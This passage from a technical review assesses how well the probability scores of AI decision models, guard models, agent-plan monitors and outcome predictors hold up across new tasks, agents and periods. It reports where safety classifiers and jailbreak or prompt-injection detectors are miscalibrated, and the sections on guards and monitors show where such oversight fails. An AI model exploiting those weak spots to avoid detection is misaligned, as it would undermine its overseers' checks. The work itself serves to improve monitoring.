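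An operator can also read the wrong field in Laya's output. For choices and ratings, the "confidence" field measures how concentrated the whole distribution is, and a separate field gives the probability of the answer. On 1,040 such questions, accuracy was 68.8%. The "confidence" field averaged 0.469 and had an ECE of 0.307, while the probability field had an ECE of 0.072. Using the probability field still doesn't make a threshold safe. A rule that accepted answers with a probability of at least 0.9 would have accepted answers to 34% of all the questions, and 16% of the accepted answers would have been wrong.

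Khan and Misri also measured two other Laya releases on the same questions. The plain average of calibration error over groups was 0.181 for Laya Typed-Decisions and 0.306 for the multilingual model. The median was 0.059 for 30 models they had fine-tuned on data from the same generator as the test questions. This fits the view that a released model's calibration depends on how closely the maker's data resemble the test data, though the 30 models are variants of one training recipe.

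### Jev on common and rare positives

Deußer and colleagues sent 346,009 requests to one fixed version of Jev, using 37 public datasets and the labels that came with them. They wrote one request template per dataset, tried it on 20 examples from outside the test data, and then left it unchanged. They sent the same requests to two open language models and measured ECE with 15 equal-width bins:

| Type of question | Datasets | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
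|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among options | 22 | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| One yes/no question | 8 | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| A yes/no question for each of many labels | 3 | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |

Jev's probabilities for choices are good overall, but three large datasets supply 63% of those answers. The median ECE over the 22 datasets is 0.028, while the mean is 0.061 because Jev does much worse on a few of them. Its highest ECE is 0.279, on a set of social media posts to be sorted by emotion. Jev was over-confident on 20 of the 22 datasets, and its error tended to be largest where its accuracy was lowest. Its lead over Qwen depends on how the datasets are weighted. Jev's mean ECE is 0.074 and Qwen's is 0.075 when all 33 datasets with a choice or yes/no question count equally.

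The last row of the table matters most for safety classifiers because its positives are rare. For each text, Deußer and colleagues asked whether each of 28 emotions, eight kinds of harmful content or eight kinds of unfair contract clause was present. Jev's mean probability of yes was 0.209, but yes was the correct answer to only 4.1% of the questions. An operator who added up the scores for 10,000 such questions would expect 2,090 positives and find 410. The difference between the two rates, 0.168, equals the ECE, so the scores are too high in practically every bin. A model that always returned 0 would have an ECE of only 0.041.

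Deußer and colleagues attribute this to Jev answering each question in isolation, so that it cannot take into account that only one or two of the 28 emotions usually apply. About 85% of these questions come from the emotion dataset, so the figure is less informative about moderation. For the first category in each dataset, the ECE was 0.176 for emotions, 0.088 for contract clauses and 0.036 for harmful content.

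Asking a single question doesn't prevent the problem. In AGB-DE, the set of German consumer contracts, 4.9% of the clauses are void, and Jev's ECE was 0.264. Scores cannot fall below 0, so underestimates can contribute no more than the base rate to the ECE. At least 0.215 of the error must come from overestimates, and Jev's mean score must have been at least 0.215, more than four times the true rate. Pooling the single yes/no questions hides this overestimation, because Jev's pooled mean score for yes is 0.465, slightly below the observed rate of 0.518. The ECEs of the eight datasets range from 0.016 (toxic messages to a chatbot) to 0.264 (AGB-DE). Their average, weighted by dataset size, is about 0.09, compared with an ECE of 0.052 when the datasets are pooled.

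Deußer and colleagues then chose thresholds on 1,000 labelled examples and applied them to the test data. They measured F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of positives that a classifier finds. On UNFAIR-ToS, the dataset of unfair clauses, F1 was 0.50 at the default threshold of 0.5 and 0.75 at the chosen one. For attempts to jailbreak a chatbot, a threshold of 0.85 raised F1 from 0.717 to 0.833.

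A threshold that high is itself a sign of miscalibration. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × positives found / (items flagged + all positives)

Flagging one more item with probability p adds 2p to the numerator of F1 on average and 1 to the denominator. F1 therefore rises only if 2p is greater than its current value, so the best threshold for calibrated scores is half the F1 it achieves, and never more than 0.5. For the jailbreaks it would be about 0.42. The tuned thresholds for the 28 emotions had a median of 0.86. Raising the threshold improves the decisions but doesn't change the scores, which still predict far too many positives.

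Tuning didn't always help. Qwen's F1 for jailbreaks fell slightly, from 0.743 to 0.726, when the tuned threshold met the test data.

On the 116 texts of the prompt-injection test, the default threshold of 0.5 was too high instead. Jev found only 50% of the injections (95% interval 37% to 63%), despite its AUROC of 0.982. Its accuracy was 74.1% with no false alarms, so all 30 errors were misses, which means the set contains 60 injections and 56 harmless texts. Having no false alarms among 56 harmless texts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 5%. If 0.5% of an operator's traffic were injections, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 20 false alarms for each injection caught. The test shows that 0.5 was a poor threshold on this dataset, where about half the texts are injections, but it can't establish a good one for an operator's own traffic.

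A model may also score misleadingly well on public test data that were in its training set. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Jev did better on questions that require calculation than on the rest, 94.3% against 91.3%. Both open models did worse on the calculation questions than on the rest, and TypeSafe AI itself lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses. Deußer and colleagues consider exposure to the questions during training the most plausible explanation, although they cannot confirm it. Training on the answers can make a model confident and correct on the test questions, but that benefit won't extend to new traffic.

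### Eight models on the same six tasks

The Jev audit compares many tasks but only one decision model. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) gave eight decision models the same requests. They studied automated gates, the points where a program acts on a model's answer without a person checking it. They used top-label confidence and ten equal-mass bins.

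The workflow task has 2,000 synthetic questions about agent traces, customer service, invoices and security incidents. The intent task has 600 requests to a virtual assistant, and the classifier matches each one to one of 150 possible meanings. The other four tasks have about 500 items each. In these, the classifier predicts whether an online conversation will turn into a personal attack, whether a participant holds a position of power, which of six emotions a post expresses, and how polite a request is.

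Each cell below gives the ECE as shipped, then the ECE after temperature scaling. Rafe and Das fitted the temperatures on other labelled items from the same task.

| Model | Workflows | Intents | Attack | Power | Emotion | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.033 → 0.032 | 0.032 → 0.032 | 0.365 → 0.084 | 0.247 → 0.069 | 0.314 → 0.073 | 0.085 → 0.048 |
| Laya, English | 0.156 → 0.068 | refused | 0.065 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.049 | 0.327 → 0.069 | 0.190 → 0.066 |
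| Laya, multilingual | 0.279 → 0.044 | 0.031 → 0.010 | 0.173 → 0.080 | 0.217 → 0.040 | 0.269 → 0.071 | 0.163 → 0.031 |
| Kev-0.8B | 0.060 → 0.070 | 0.254 → 0.087 | 0.183 → 0.043 | 0.153 → 0.064 | 0.073 → 0.074 | 0.125 → 0.042 |
| Kev-9B | 0.087 → 0.047 | 0.377 → 0.046 | 0.270 → 0.075 | 0.120 → 0.037 | 0.057 → 0.051 | 0.150 → 0.094 |
| decider-2b | 0.094 → 0.036 | 0.035 → 0.025 | 0.444 → 0.081 | 0.228 → 0.055 | 0.043 → 0.034 | 0.236 → 0.065 |
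| this-that-model-1.0 | 0.196 → 0.040 | 0.055 → 0.023 | 0.466 → 0.105 | 0.296 → 0.037 | 0.111 → 0.039 | 0.452 → 0.070 |
| Nimble-9B | 0.057 → 0.026 | 0.069 → 0.037 | 0.345 → 0.050 | 0.337 → 0.064 | 0.287 → 0.050 | 0.170 → 0.077 |

Every model's shipped calibration error is at least four times as high on its worst task as on its best, and for decider-2b it is almost 13 times as high. Jev has the lowest error of the eight models on workflows and the third highest on predicting attacks. Its accuracy on predicting attacks was 55.8%, where guessing would achieve 50%. Its ECE on that task was 0.365, which implies a mean confidence of about 0.92 if it was overconfident in nearly all bins. An operator who had checked Jev only on workflows or intents would have had no warning of this error.

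The contrast between Jev's tasks also appears in the audit by Deußer and colleagues, who used different templates and bins. They found an ECE of 0.025 on intents from the same collection and 0.279 on the same emotion data. The differences between tasks therefore don't seem to be a product of one test setup.

A low ECE in the table doesn't always mean a useful model. The multilingual Laya has an ECE of 0.031 on intents but answered only 0.5% of them correctly. The option descriptions didn't fit into its input, and its confidence was close to zero throughout, which roughly matched its accuracy.

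Kev-9B shows how a correction that its maker fitted on one kind of data can do harm on another. It ships with a temperature of 2.30, and its maker reports an ECE of 0.042 on data from outside the training domains. On the 150 intents that temperature raised the ECE from 0.051 to 0.377. To see how, suppose the logit of the best option is 8 higher than all the others, which are equal. With K options, its probability at temperature T is

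e^(8/T) / (e^(8/T) + K − 1)

Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 2.3 lowers the top option's probability from 0.999 to 0.89 when there are five options. With 150 options, it falls from 0.95 to 0.18 because the other 149 each gain a little. Rafe and Das confirmed the effect of the option count by asking Kev-9B about the same 600 requests with 5, 20, 50 and 150 options. Its error rose as options were added.

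They also tested the emotion question on a second dataset, 492 Reddit comments with emotion labels that human raters had agreed on. The first dataset takes its labels from hashtags. Jev's shipped ECE fell from 0.314 on the first dataset to 0.203 on the second, while decider-2b's rose from 0.043 to 0.072. Part of the first dataset was in decider-2b's training data, and the model's accuracy fell from 80.3% on the first dataset to 61.8% on the second. The datasets differ in both texts and labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much of Jev's apparent error came from unreliable hashtags.

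Temperature scaling with a task's own labels lowered nearly every large error. It is hard to say how much error remains on the four smaller tasks, because many of their errors after scaling are no larger than chance would produce. With 500 items in ten bins, each bin has 50 items, and at an accuracy of 55% chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.056. Rafe and Das report errors after scaling of 0.031 to 0.105 on individual tasks but only 0.026 to 0.038 when the four tasks are pooled, and they attribute the difference to errors that cancel. But pooling also makes each bin four times as large, which halves the chance gap to 0.028, so noise could explain much of the difference.

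Scaling doesn't help a model tell the cases apart, either. None of the eight models predicted attacks with more than 57% accuracy, so their calibrated confidence must be near 0.5 for almost every conversation.

The workflow column comes closest to an operator's agent traffic, but it averages agent traces with three other kinds of record. Its labels are also weak, because each is the consensus of three answers from a small language model, and a fresh answer from that model matched such a consensus only 73.5% of the time. Jev's low ECE there means its confidence matches how often it agrees with the small model's consensus, which may differ from how often it is right. Rafe and Das describe their benchmarks as stand-ins for operating gates.

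### A risk scorer for agent plans

The fourth audit concerns a monitor, presented in *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026), that inspects an agent's plan before any tool runs. It uses nine fixed rules and a scan of the tools' inputs to check for violations such as missing permissions or exposed passwords. A logistic regression on nine features of the plan, including its length and whether it contains an irreversible step, adds a risk score. Before release, the team recalibrated this score with Platt scaling fitted on 60 examples. They report that this cut the ECE by a factor of about 6.5 to 0.013, which implies roughly 0.085 before recalibration. The test set has 128 synthetic examples.

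A sample of 128 examples is too small to confirm an ECE of 0.013. Hossain and colleagues also report a Brier score of 0.041, which is the mean squared difference between score and label. For a perfectly calibrated scorer, the expected Brier score is the average of s(1 − s), the variance of the labels, where s is the score. With 128 independent examples in a single bin, the gap between the mean score and the positive rate would then have a standard deviation of √(0.041/128) = 0.018 and an average size of 0.014. Using more bins can only raise that average. A perfectly calibrated scorer would therefore show a slightly larger ECE on average than they measured, and the true overall gap could still be 3 percentage points in either direction.

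The examples aren't independent, either. All 428 in the benchmark come from nine templates, so the 128 test examples average about 14 per template. If labels from the same template had a correlation of only 0.2 after accounting for the scores, those 128 would be equivalent to about 35 independent examples. The stated sizes of the training, validation and test sets also add up to 491 rather than 428, so some examples may appear in more than one set. The drop from 0.085 may well be real, but it was measured only on new plans from familiar templates.

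The score also has a limited role in the monitor. Changing its thresholds didn't change the share of unsafe test plans that the monitor caught, because the monitor caught them with its rules. The score mainly determines whether the monitor blocks a plan that breaks one critical rule or asks the user for confirmation. It moved 35 of the 128 plans from confirmation to blocking, and blocking was the correct label for all 35.

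A second benchmark, AgentHarm, contains 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks, which often use the same tools. Hossain and colleagues gave the monitor the list of tools but not the user's request. Its precision was 50.8%, about what random flagging would achieve on a balanced set. The monitor gives harmful and harmless plans the same score if they have the same nine features, and a Platt fit on 60 template examples can't determine what fraction of those plans are harmful in a new agent's traffic.

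Hossain and colleagues leave testing on real agent traces to future work. The other three audits tested general-purpose decision models, so none of the four shows how a safety classifier's calibration varies between sources of real agent traffic.

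## Tests on agents, domains and periods absent from the fitting data

Developers rarely publish their training data, so auditors of a released classifier usually can't tell which test items are new to it. A researcher who trains the classifier can control this by leaving out one agent, domain or period, fitting the classifier and its recalibration map on the rest, and applying both unchanged to the part left out.

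### Coding agents left out of training

Cao ran this test with ten coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that each agent attempted. After every step of a run, the outcome predictor returns one score for eventual success and one for eventual failure. Boosted decision trees compute these scores from the agent's actions and tool feedback, and Platt scaling fitted on validation runs calibrates the scores. When either score reaches 0.95, an evaluator can stop the run and record the predicted outcome, which saves the cost of the remaining steps.

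With one agent left out at a time, 2,822 of the 4,989 runs reached the threshold:

| Predicted outcome | Runs stopped | Mean score | Share correct | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 2,465 | 0.966 | 94.6% | +0.019 |
| Failure | 357 | 0.961 | 85.4% | +0.106 |

These are signed gaps at the stopping point, not ECEs. All the scores there are 0.95 or higher, so the gaps show whether an evaluator can trust the threshold, but not whether a score of 0.2 is calibrated. A predictor that is calibrated over all steps could still be overconfident at the stopping point, because a run ends the first time its score reaches 0.95, and a long run has many steps at which random error can push the score that high.

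The errors varied with the agents' success rates, as expected under label shift. The predictor tended to overstate the chance of success more for agents that succeeded less often (rank correlation −0.79), and the chance of failure more for agents that succeeded more often (+0.64). The extreme case was Gemini 3 Pro, whose test runs all counted as successes. The predictor wrongly stopped 25 of them as failures, with an average score of 0.958.

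Correcting for each agent's true success rate left three large errors among the other nine agents. But ten different predictors scored the ten agents, and each predictor was trained without the agent it scored. A difference between the gaps for GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.6, for example, could therefore come from the predictors instead of the agents.

Cao's shared-predictor control rules out this explanation. Cao left out two agents at a time, trained one predictor on the other eight, and applied it to both left-out agents, so the two shared the same trees, Platt scaling and tasks. Cao then computed the difference between the two agents' corrected gaps for each of the 45 pairs among the ten agents.

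The median difference was 0.018 for predictions of success, over 45 pairs, and 0.039 for predictions of failure, over the 35 pairs with enough stopped runs. Cao had decided in advance to count a median of at least 0.05 as evidence of broad differences between agents, so neither result qualified. The 95% interval for success ends at 0.030, which makes a median of 0.05 implausible, but the interval for failure runs from 0.032 to 0.064, so a median of 0.05 remains possible there.

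A median over pairs can also be small when a few agents have large errors. Each agent belongs to only nine of the 45 pairs, so if one agent had an error of 0.14 and the other nine had none, 36 pairs would show no difference and the median would be zero. It would still be zero with two such agents, because at least 28 pairs would show no difference. The control therefore suggests that most of these agents are alike for the predictor, but an operator adding a new agent needs to know whether that agent is an exception, which the control doesn't measure.

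Cao found two persistent exceptions. In the original test, the predictor gave an average score of 0.97 to the GPT-5 mini runs it stopped as successes, but the agent had solved only 78% of those tasks. With the shared predictors and the correction for GPT-5 mini's success rate, the median gap was 0.138, and the gap was positive in all nine pairs. It was 0.118 on one half of the tasks and 0.149 on the other. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.975 widened the gap from 0.113 to 0.170.

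The other exception was predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6, with a median gap of 0.111 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.149) over eight usable pairs. Each pair had only 32 to 40 such predictions, so the gap amounts to about four runs that unexpectedly succeeded. A third case, predictions of failure for MiniMax M2.5, had a gap of 0.079, just under Cao's cut-off of 0.08.

The agreement across pairs is weaker evidence than it looks because the pairs aren't independent. The nine predictors for GPT-5 mini scored the same runs, and any two shared seven of their eight training agents. Their agreement still shows that the error doesn't depend on one particular training set. Cao also selected the two exceptions for their large errors in these same runs, which tends to exaggerate those errors.

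To see whether the errors recur elsewhere, Cao used 15,889 runs by 29 agents on 89 tasks from TerminalBench, which agents carry out at a command line. All the agents had the same scaffold, the software that gives a language model its tools and instructions. Cao trained new predictors on 28 agents at a time and tested each predictor on the remaining agent.

On TerminalBench, none of GPT-5 mini's runs reached the threshold for predicted success, so there was no gap to measure. For Claude Opus 4.6, 45 predictions of failure had a corrected gap of +0.062, with an interval from −0.109 to 0.256. This interval contains both zero and the gap of 0.111 from SWE-bench Verified. The TerminalBench results therefore neither replicate nor refute the two errors.

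For most agents on TerminalBench, the predictions of failure transferred well. Twenty-seven agents had enough of them to measure, and the median size of their corrected gaps was 0.010. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a gap of at least 0.08 that was clearly different from zero. All 23 predictions for it were right, but their corrected scores averaged only 0.894. The correction again used each agent's true success rate, which an operator wouldn't know for a new agent. Predictions of success remain largely untested, since only one agent had enough of them to measure.

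### Safety classifiers on unfamiliar formats

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on safety classifiers. It tests guard models, which are language models that label material as safe or unsafe. Most guards learn from users' prompts and chatbots' responses, but in agent traffic the same harm can appear as a tool call in the middle of a long log.

Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small guard for prompts and responses, had an ECE between 0.02 and 0.09 on eight test sets in those formats. Pham and colleagues then applied it to three benchmarks with other formats. ATBench contains logs of agents using tools, PolicyGuardBench pairs such logs with a written policy that the agent may have broken, and DynaBench pairs conversations with a policy. The table gives the ECE of top-label confidence on these benchmarks:

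| Guard | Designed for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Prompts and responses | 0.389 | 0.323 | 0.413 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | Prompts and responses | 0.492 | 0.414 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | Prompts and responses | 0.350 | 0.376 | 0.154 |
| AgentDoG-4B | Agent logs | 0.336 | 0.463 | 0.447 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | Agent logs with a policy | 0.450 | 0.152 | 0.082 |
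| DynaGuard-4B | User-defined policies | 0.220 | 0.457 | 0.194 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | Several formats | 0.079 | 0.100 | 0.059 |

Every guard except UniGuard has a calibration error above 0.30 on at least one benchmark. A guard's intended format does not reliably predict its calibration. AgentDoG detects unsafe agent logs best, with an F1 of 0.71 on ATBench, but its ECE there is 0.336. PolicyGuard is better calibrated on DynaBench than DynaGuard, which was designed for that kind of policy.

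Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B was both poorly calibrated and inaccurate on ATBench. Its F1 of 0.10 suggests that it labelled almost every log as safe. If it was overconfident throughout, its ECE of 0.492 means that it was right on at most 51% of the logs. Recalibration could lower its confidence, but would help find the unsafe logs only if the model tended to give them higher scores than the safe ones.

On live traffic with few unsafe logs, a guard that labels every log safe could still have a very low ECE. The large errors on these benchmarks are visible partly because unsafe logs are common there.

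UniGuard starts from Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 safety cases from public datasets and had a language model rewrite them as conversations and as logs of one or several agents, which gave about 8,500 training examples. They then trained the guard to treat different versions of a case alike. A calibration penalty compares the guard's confidence on one version with the average probability it gives the correct label on the others. The penalty is twice as large for excess confidence as for a shortfall of the same size.

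Without this penalty, the ECE was 0.264, 0.381 and 0.254 on the three benchmarks. Replacing the penalty with temperature scaling, fitted on validation cases from the synthetic dataset, gave 0.224, 0.207 and 0.123, which is still much more error than with the penalty. UniGuard's training data already contained agent logs, so its success is a transfer to new versions of familiar formats. When Pham and colleagues removed the single-agent logs from training, F1 on ATBench fell from 0.66 to 0.62.

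They also tested the effect on a review queue. On the synthetic validation data, they chose a confidence threshold at which the guard would decide at least 80% of cases automatically and send the rest to a reviewer. Without the calibration penalty, the guard decided only 34% to 42% of cases on the new benchmarks, so reviewers hired to handle 20% of the traffic would have received about three times as much work as planned. With the penalty, it decided 73% to 78%. However, its F1 on the ATBench cases it decided was 0.75 instead of 0.88, because these included harder cases.

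### New robots and new kinds of question

Calibration also failed to carry over when the format stayed the same but the setting changed. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a model to judge from ten video frames and some final camera images whether a robot had completed a task. Before release, Chen fitted a temperature of 0.9 on validation data. The model returns the probability of success, and Chen measured ECE with ten equal-width bins:

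| Test videos | Number | Successes | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar robot, new recording sessions | 268 | 41% | 0.993 | 0.032 |
| Eight unseen combinations of laboratory, robot and camera setup | 459 | 57% | 0.890 | 0.148 |
| Clearly labelled clips from online contributors | 135 | 44% | 0.984 | 0.027 |

With 459 videos in ten bins, chance alone would produce an ECE of at most about 0.06, so it doesn't explain the error in the unseen settings. The reliability diagram shows that many scores there were too low. The errors in the other two rows are small enough to be mostly chance. One of the eight settings has 218 of the 459 videos and others have as few as 16, so some settings may have larger errors than the pooled figure.

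Training on robot videos improved Chen's starting model mainly where the videos were familiar. Its ECE on the familiar robot improved from 0.114 to 0.032, but its AUROC in the unseen settings worsened slightly, from 0.900 to 0.890. An operator who tested only on the familiar robot would have expected a clear improvement everywhere.

The good result on online clips applies more narrowly than the table suggests. Chen left out 65 of the original 200 clips because their outcome was unclear, and a model is probably most likely to err on these clips. Chen excluded the test clips' contributors from the training data, but that data still contained almost 14,000 other clips and demonstrations from the same online community, so the test covered new people but not a new kind of video. Chen had also looked at the test sets during development, so none of these tests was fully blind.

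Temperature scaling can reduce calibration error on one type of question and increase it on another. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) built a typed decision model that routes letters from courts to the right office. They fitted its temperatures on one set of synthetic letters and tested them on another. For questions with several options, the ECE fell from 0.188 to 0.033, and mean confidence fell from 0.865 to 0.698, close to the accuracy of 0.678. For yes/no questions, the ECE rose from 0.012 to 0.030, so the temperature didn't transfer well even between two synthetic sets.

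They then applied it to public datasets. On short requests to a virtual assistant, with four possible meanings to choose from, the log loss rose from 0.123 to 0.232. Log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct answer, so the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct answer fell from 88% to 79%.

The model was right on about 96% of these requests, compared with 68% of the synthetic questions. An invented example shows how this difference changes the effect of a temperature. Suppose a model always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01. A temperature of 2 lowers the top probability to 0.77 and raises the others to 0.08. If the model is right 68% of the time, as on the harder synthetic questions, this reduces its overconfidence, and the log loss falls from 1.49 to 1.00. If it is right 96% of the time,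 as on the easier requests, the same temperature makes it underconfident, and the log loss rises from 0.21 to 0.36.

When Antunes and colleagues fitted the calibration on real legal documents, the calibration error was low on new ones. They trained a version of the model to recognize 28 types of document and calibrated it on a validation set. The ECE was 0.011 on 9,092 documents from other court cases. The labels came from the language model the company already used for this work, so the ECE measures agreement with that model rather than correctness.

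The test also left out the 87% of documents that the older model had labelled unknown, mostly because they belonged to none of the 28 types. The new model uses a separate score to detect such documents, but it rejected only 58% of a sample of them. An operator who ran the model on the full stream would therefore get probabilities for many documents to which the measured calibration doesn't apply.

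### A frozen map on new simulated missions

Calibration also held up well in a simulation where software agents plan rescues during a flood (Chang 2026, *TRW*). Before sending a boat, the system estimates the probability that a waterway is passable. It starts with a rough estimate and converts it to this probability using an isotonic map, which Chang fitted once and then froze.

Chang tested the fitting procedure on simulated data held out from each fit. A random seed determines how each simulation unfolds, and all claims from one seed went into either the data for fitting the map or the data for testing it. Otherwise, the map could be fitted to one claim from a flood and tested on a nearly identical claim from the same flood. The ECE was 0.00477.

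Calibration carried over here because the fitting and test data were very similar. The same simulator generated both, using the same map of waterways and rules for floods, and both used the same type of prediction, one time step ahead. Only the random events differed. The geography is real, but Chang simulated the missions, observations and failures. The result shows that an isotonic map can work very well on new samples from one distribution, but it doesn't test a change of distribution.

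Chang therefore limits the calibration claim to this mixture of simulated situations and to predictions one step ahead. The claim also concerns an average over all waterways, so errors on different routes may cancel. The system records which versions of the predictor and the calibration produced each of its claims. After an update, it holds back decisions with serious consequences until the new version passes its own checks. An operator of a safety classifier can adopt the same rule, since a recalibration map fitted to one version's scores may not suit the next version's.

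### Network attacks on later days

In *VX-One*, Santillana (2026) tested whether calibration holds when the period changes. The model, also called VX-One, is a small neural network that estimates the probability that a network connection is an attack. Santillana compared it with boosted trees, random forests and other standard classifiers, and fitted temperatures for all of them on validation data. One of the datasets, CIC-IDS2017, contains 2.83 million connections recorded over five days.

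Santillana split this dataset in two ways. One split mixed connections from all days, and every main classifier ranked attacks almost perfectly, with an ECE of at most 0.001. The other took the test data from different days than the training data, and VX-One's AUROC fell to an average of 0.73 over three training runs, while the boosted trees' AUROC fell to 0.64. Under this temporal drift, Santillana reports that ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.40 for every method.

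The mixed split was misleading because connections from the same attack were in both the training and test data. An operator who tests a classifier on a random sample of old agent traffic makes the same mistake if runs from one incident are in both sets.

The failure was probably caused by a change in the attacks rather than by the passage of time. Different attacks took place on different days, and the test period included a family of attacks absent from training. A new kind of attack could have ruined the calibration within an hour, and it might have stayed intact through a quiet month, so this result doesn't show that calibration generally decays this much in a few days.

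Santillana also left one family of attacks out of training at a time. On another dataset, UNSW-NB15, VX-One detected each of the nine left-out families, with a median AUROC of about 0.99. On CIC-IDS2017, it did worse than chance on reconnaissance, the probing that precedes an attack, so harmless connections tended to score higher than these attacks. VX-One could recognize a new attack if it resembled the known ones more than it resembled harmless traffic. These tests measure ranking, so even the good results don't show that the scores were calibrated for the new families.

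### Which kinds of shift occurred

Label shift alone leaves AUROC unchanged, so a change in AUROC is a sign of some other shift. In the robot test, successes rose from 41% on the familiar robot to 57% in the unseen settings. A label shift of that size would multiply the odds of success by about 1.9, which could explain why many scores were too low. But AUROC also fell from 0.993 to 0.890, so the videos within each class must have changed too, and the odds formula alone couldn't have corrected the scores.

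The network test also involves more than a label shift, so a correction that assumes label shift could make the scores worse. If the new attacks receive low scores, a method that estimates the base rate from the scores will produce an estimate that is too low and reduce every score further. Reweighting old connections doesn't help either, because the old data contain no examples of the new attack family.

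Label shift explains only part of the error in Cao's results. The true success rates accounted for much of the pooled error in predictions of failure, but not for the errors on GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.6. Cao didn't analyse which features of those runs led to the prediction errors, so the rest could come from covariate shift, concept shift or both.

Rewriting a harmful case as an agent log changes the guard's input but not whether the case is harmful, so it is a covariate shift to inputs unlike the training data. In the policy benchmarks, one policy may allow an action that another forbids, which is a concept shift for a guard that ignores the policy text.

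### From benchmark agents to live traffic

Calibration can break even when only the agent is new, as in each of Cao's tests. All ten agents attempted the same 500 tasks, and the predictor was still wrong by about 0.14 in one case. A new agent on live traffic usually brings new tasks, tools and permissions as well. These additional changes give no reason to expect more reliable calibration in general, although errors in opposite directions can cancel.

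Tests on the 27 TerminalBench agents show that failure predictions can carry over to a new model when the tasks and the scaffold stay the same. This result is relevant to an operator who replaces the language model inside an existing agent, but much less relevant to one who installs a different agent for different work.

The number of agents also limits the conclusions. Two of the ten agents on SWE-bench Verified had a persistent error. Even if the ten were a random sample of all coding agents, the 95% interval for the share with such an error would run from 3% to 56%. Thousands more runs by the same ten agents would give more precise estimates of their errors but would hardly narrow this interval.

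Cao applied the predictor to runs that had already finished, so its scores couldn't affect what the agents did. A live classifier that blocks an action changes the rest of the run, because the agent may give up, ask for permission or try another route to the same goal. The classifier then scores actions that would not have occurred without it, and its calibration on old logs may not apply to them.

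An operator who already runs several agents can repeat the leave-one-agent-out test on their labelled traffic. For each agent, the operator fits the recalibration map on the others, then measures the signed gap above the threshold on that agent. The range of these gaps roughly indicates how wrong the shipped or refitted scores might be for the next agent. This range also reflects differences in tasks and tools, which Cao's design held fixed. But some of the spread will be due to chance, especially for agents with few positives, and the next agent may differ from all the earlier ones. Cao therefore recommends checking the classifier's decisions directly on a new agent before relying on them to stop its runs.

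## Experiments in recalibration on new traffic

If a check on a new agent shows that the shipped scores are wrong, the operator can fit a recalibration map on labels from that agent's own traffic:

1. Label a sample of the region's actions, and save each action's logit, or its score with all its decimals.
2. Divide the labelled actions into five parts, keeping actions from the same run together.
3. Fit the map on four parts, apply it to the fifth, and rotate until every action has a corrected probability from a map that never used its label. This is called cross-fitting.
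4. Measure the signed gap, the ECE and the counts above the threshold on these corrected probabilities.
5. Leave out a whole source, such as one customer or one kind of task, fit the map on the rest, and measure the error on that source.
6. Fit the final map on all the labels.

Cross-fitting estimates the error on more traffic of the same kind. Leaving out a source gives a better idea of the error when the agent starts on different work.

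### Why the error on the fitting items is too low

Suppose histogram binning puts 1,000 labelled actions in a bin where the true harm rate is 0.005. We would expect 5 harmful actions, but this sample contains 8, so the map returns 0.008 for the whole bin. The gap between the returned value and the harm rate is zero on the actions used for fitting. On new traffic with the same true rate, it is 0.003, more than half the true rate. This gap comes from sampling error in the fitting labels, so detecting it requires labels that were not used for fitting.

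Khan and Misri measured this effect when they refitted Laya, the open typed decision model, on their 1,065 synthetic questions. The figures are unweighted averages of the ECE over the four groups of questions, each of which has its own recalibration map. The shipped probabilities have an average ECE of 0.143.

| Map | Same items for fitting and testing | Cross-fitted, one split | Cross-fitted, mean of ten splits |
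|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.078 |
| Platt | 0.035 | 0.078 | 0.046 |
| Histogram, up to 8 bins | 0.000 | 0.059 | 0.076 |
| Isotonic | 0.000 | 0.108 | 0.074 |

Scores recalibrated with histogram binning or isotonic regression appear perfectly calibrated on the items used for fitting. Temperature scaling fits only one number per group, so its calibration error hardly changes between the fitting items and held-out items.

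The ranking of the maps is uncertain. Khan and Misri attribute the differences between splits to chance, but the single-split results for Platt scaling and isotonic regression are about five or six reported standard deviations from the ten-split means. So something else may differ between the two calculations.

### One temperature for everything, or one per group

Fitting a single temperature to all the questions made Laya's calibration worse. It raised the pooled ECE from 0.073 to 0.173 and the group average from 0.143 to 0.210. The fit multiplied every shipped temperature by 2.43, but questions with 12 options needed a multiplier of 4.20 and those with three to five options needed 0.75. Laya was already underconfident on the questions with three to five options, and the higher temperature lowered its confidence further.

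The log loss for whether an answer was right still fell, from 0.694 to 0.660. Log loss penalizes confident errors on 12-option questions very heavily, so reducing them lowered the total by more than the worse predictions for the much larger group raised it. An operator who fits one map to the labels of all agents runs the same risk, and can't rule it out by checking that log loss fell.

A separate temperature for each group worked much better:

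| Group | Questions | Multiplier (95% interval) | ECE as shipped | ECE after cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, 3 to 5 options | 681 | 0.75 (0.64 to 0.82) | 0.054 | 0.051 |
| Choice, 12 options | 270 | 4.20 (3.59 to 4.54) | 0.225 | 0.059 |
| Rating, 3 to 5 levels | 89 | 1.03 (0.75 to 1.41) | 0.137 | 0.116 |
| Yes/no | 25 | 0.47 (0.20 to 0.88) | 0.154 | 0.068 |

The group average fell from 0.143 to 0.073, and the pooled ECE fell from 0.073 to 0.039. Most of the improvement came from the 12-option questions. Almost a third came from the 25 yes/no questions, whose original error could have been due to chance. The largest group barely improved.

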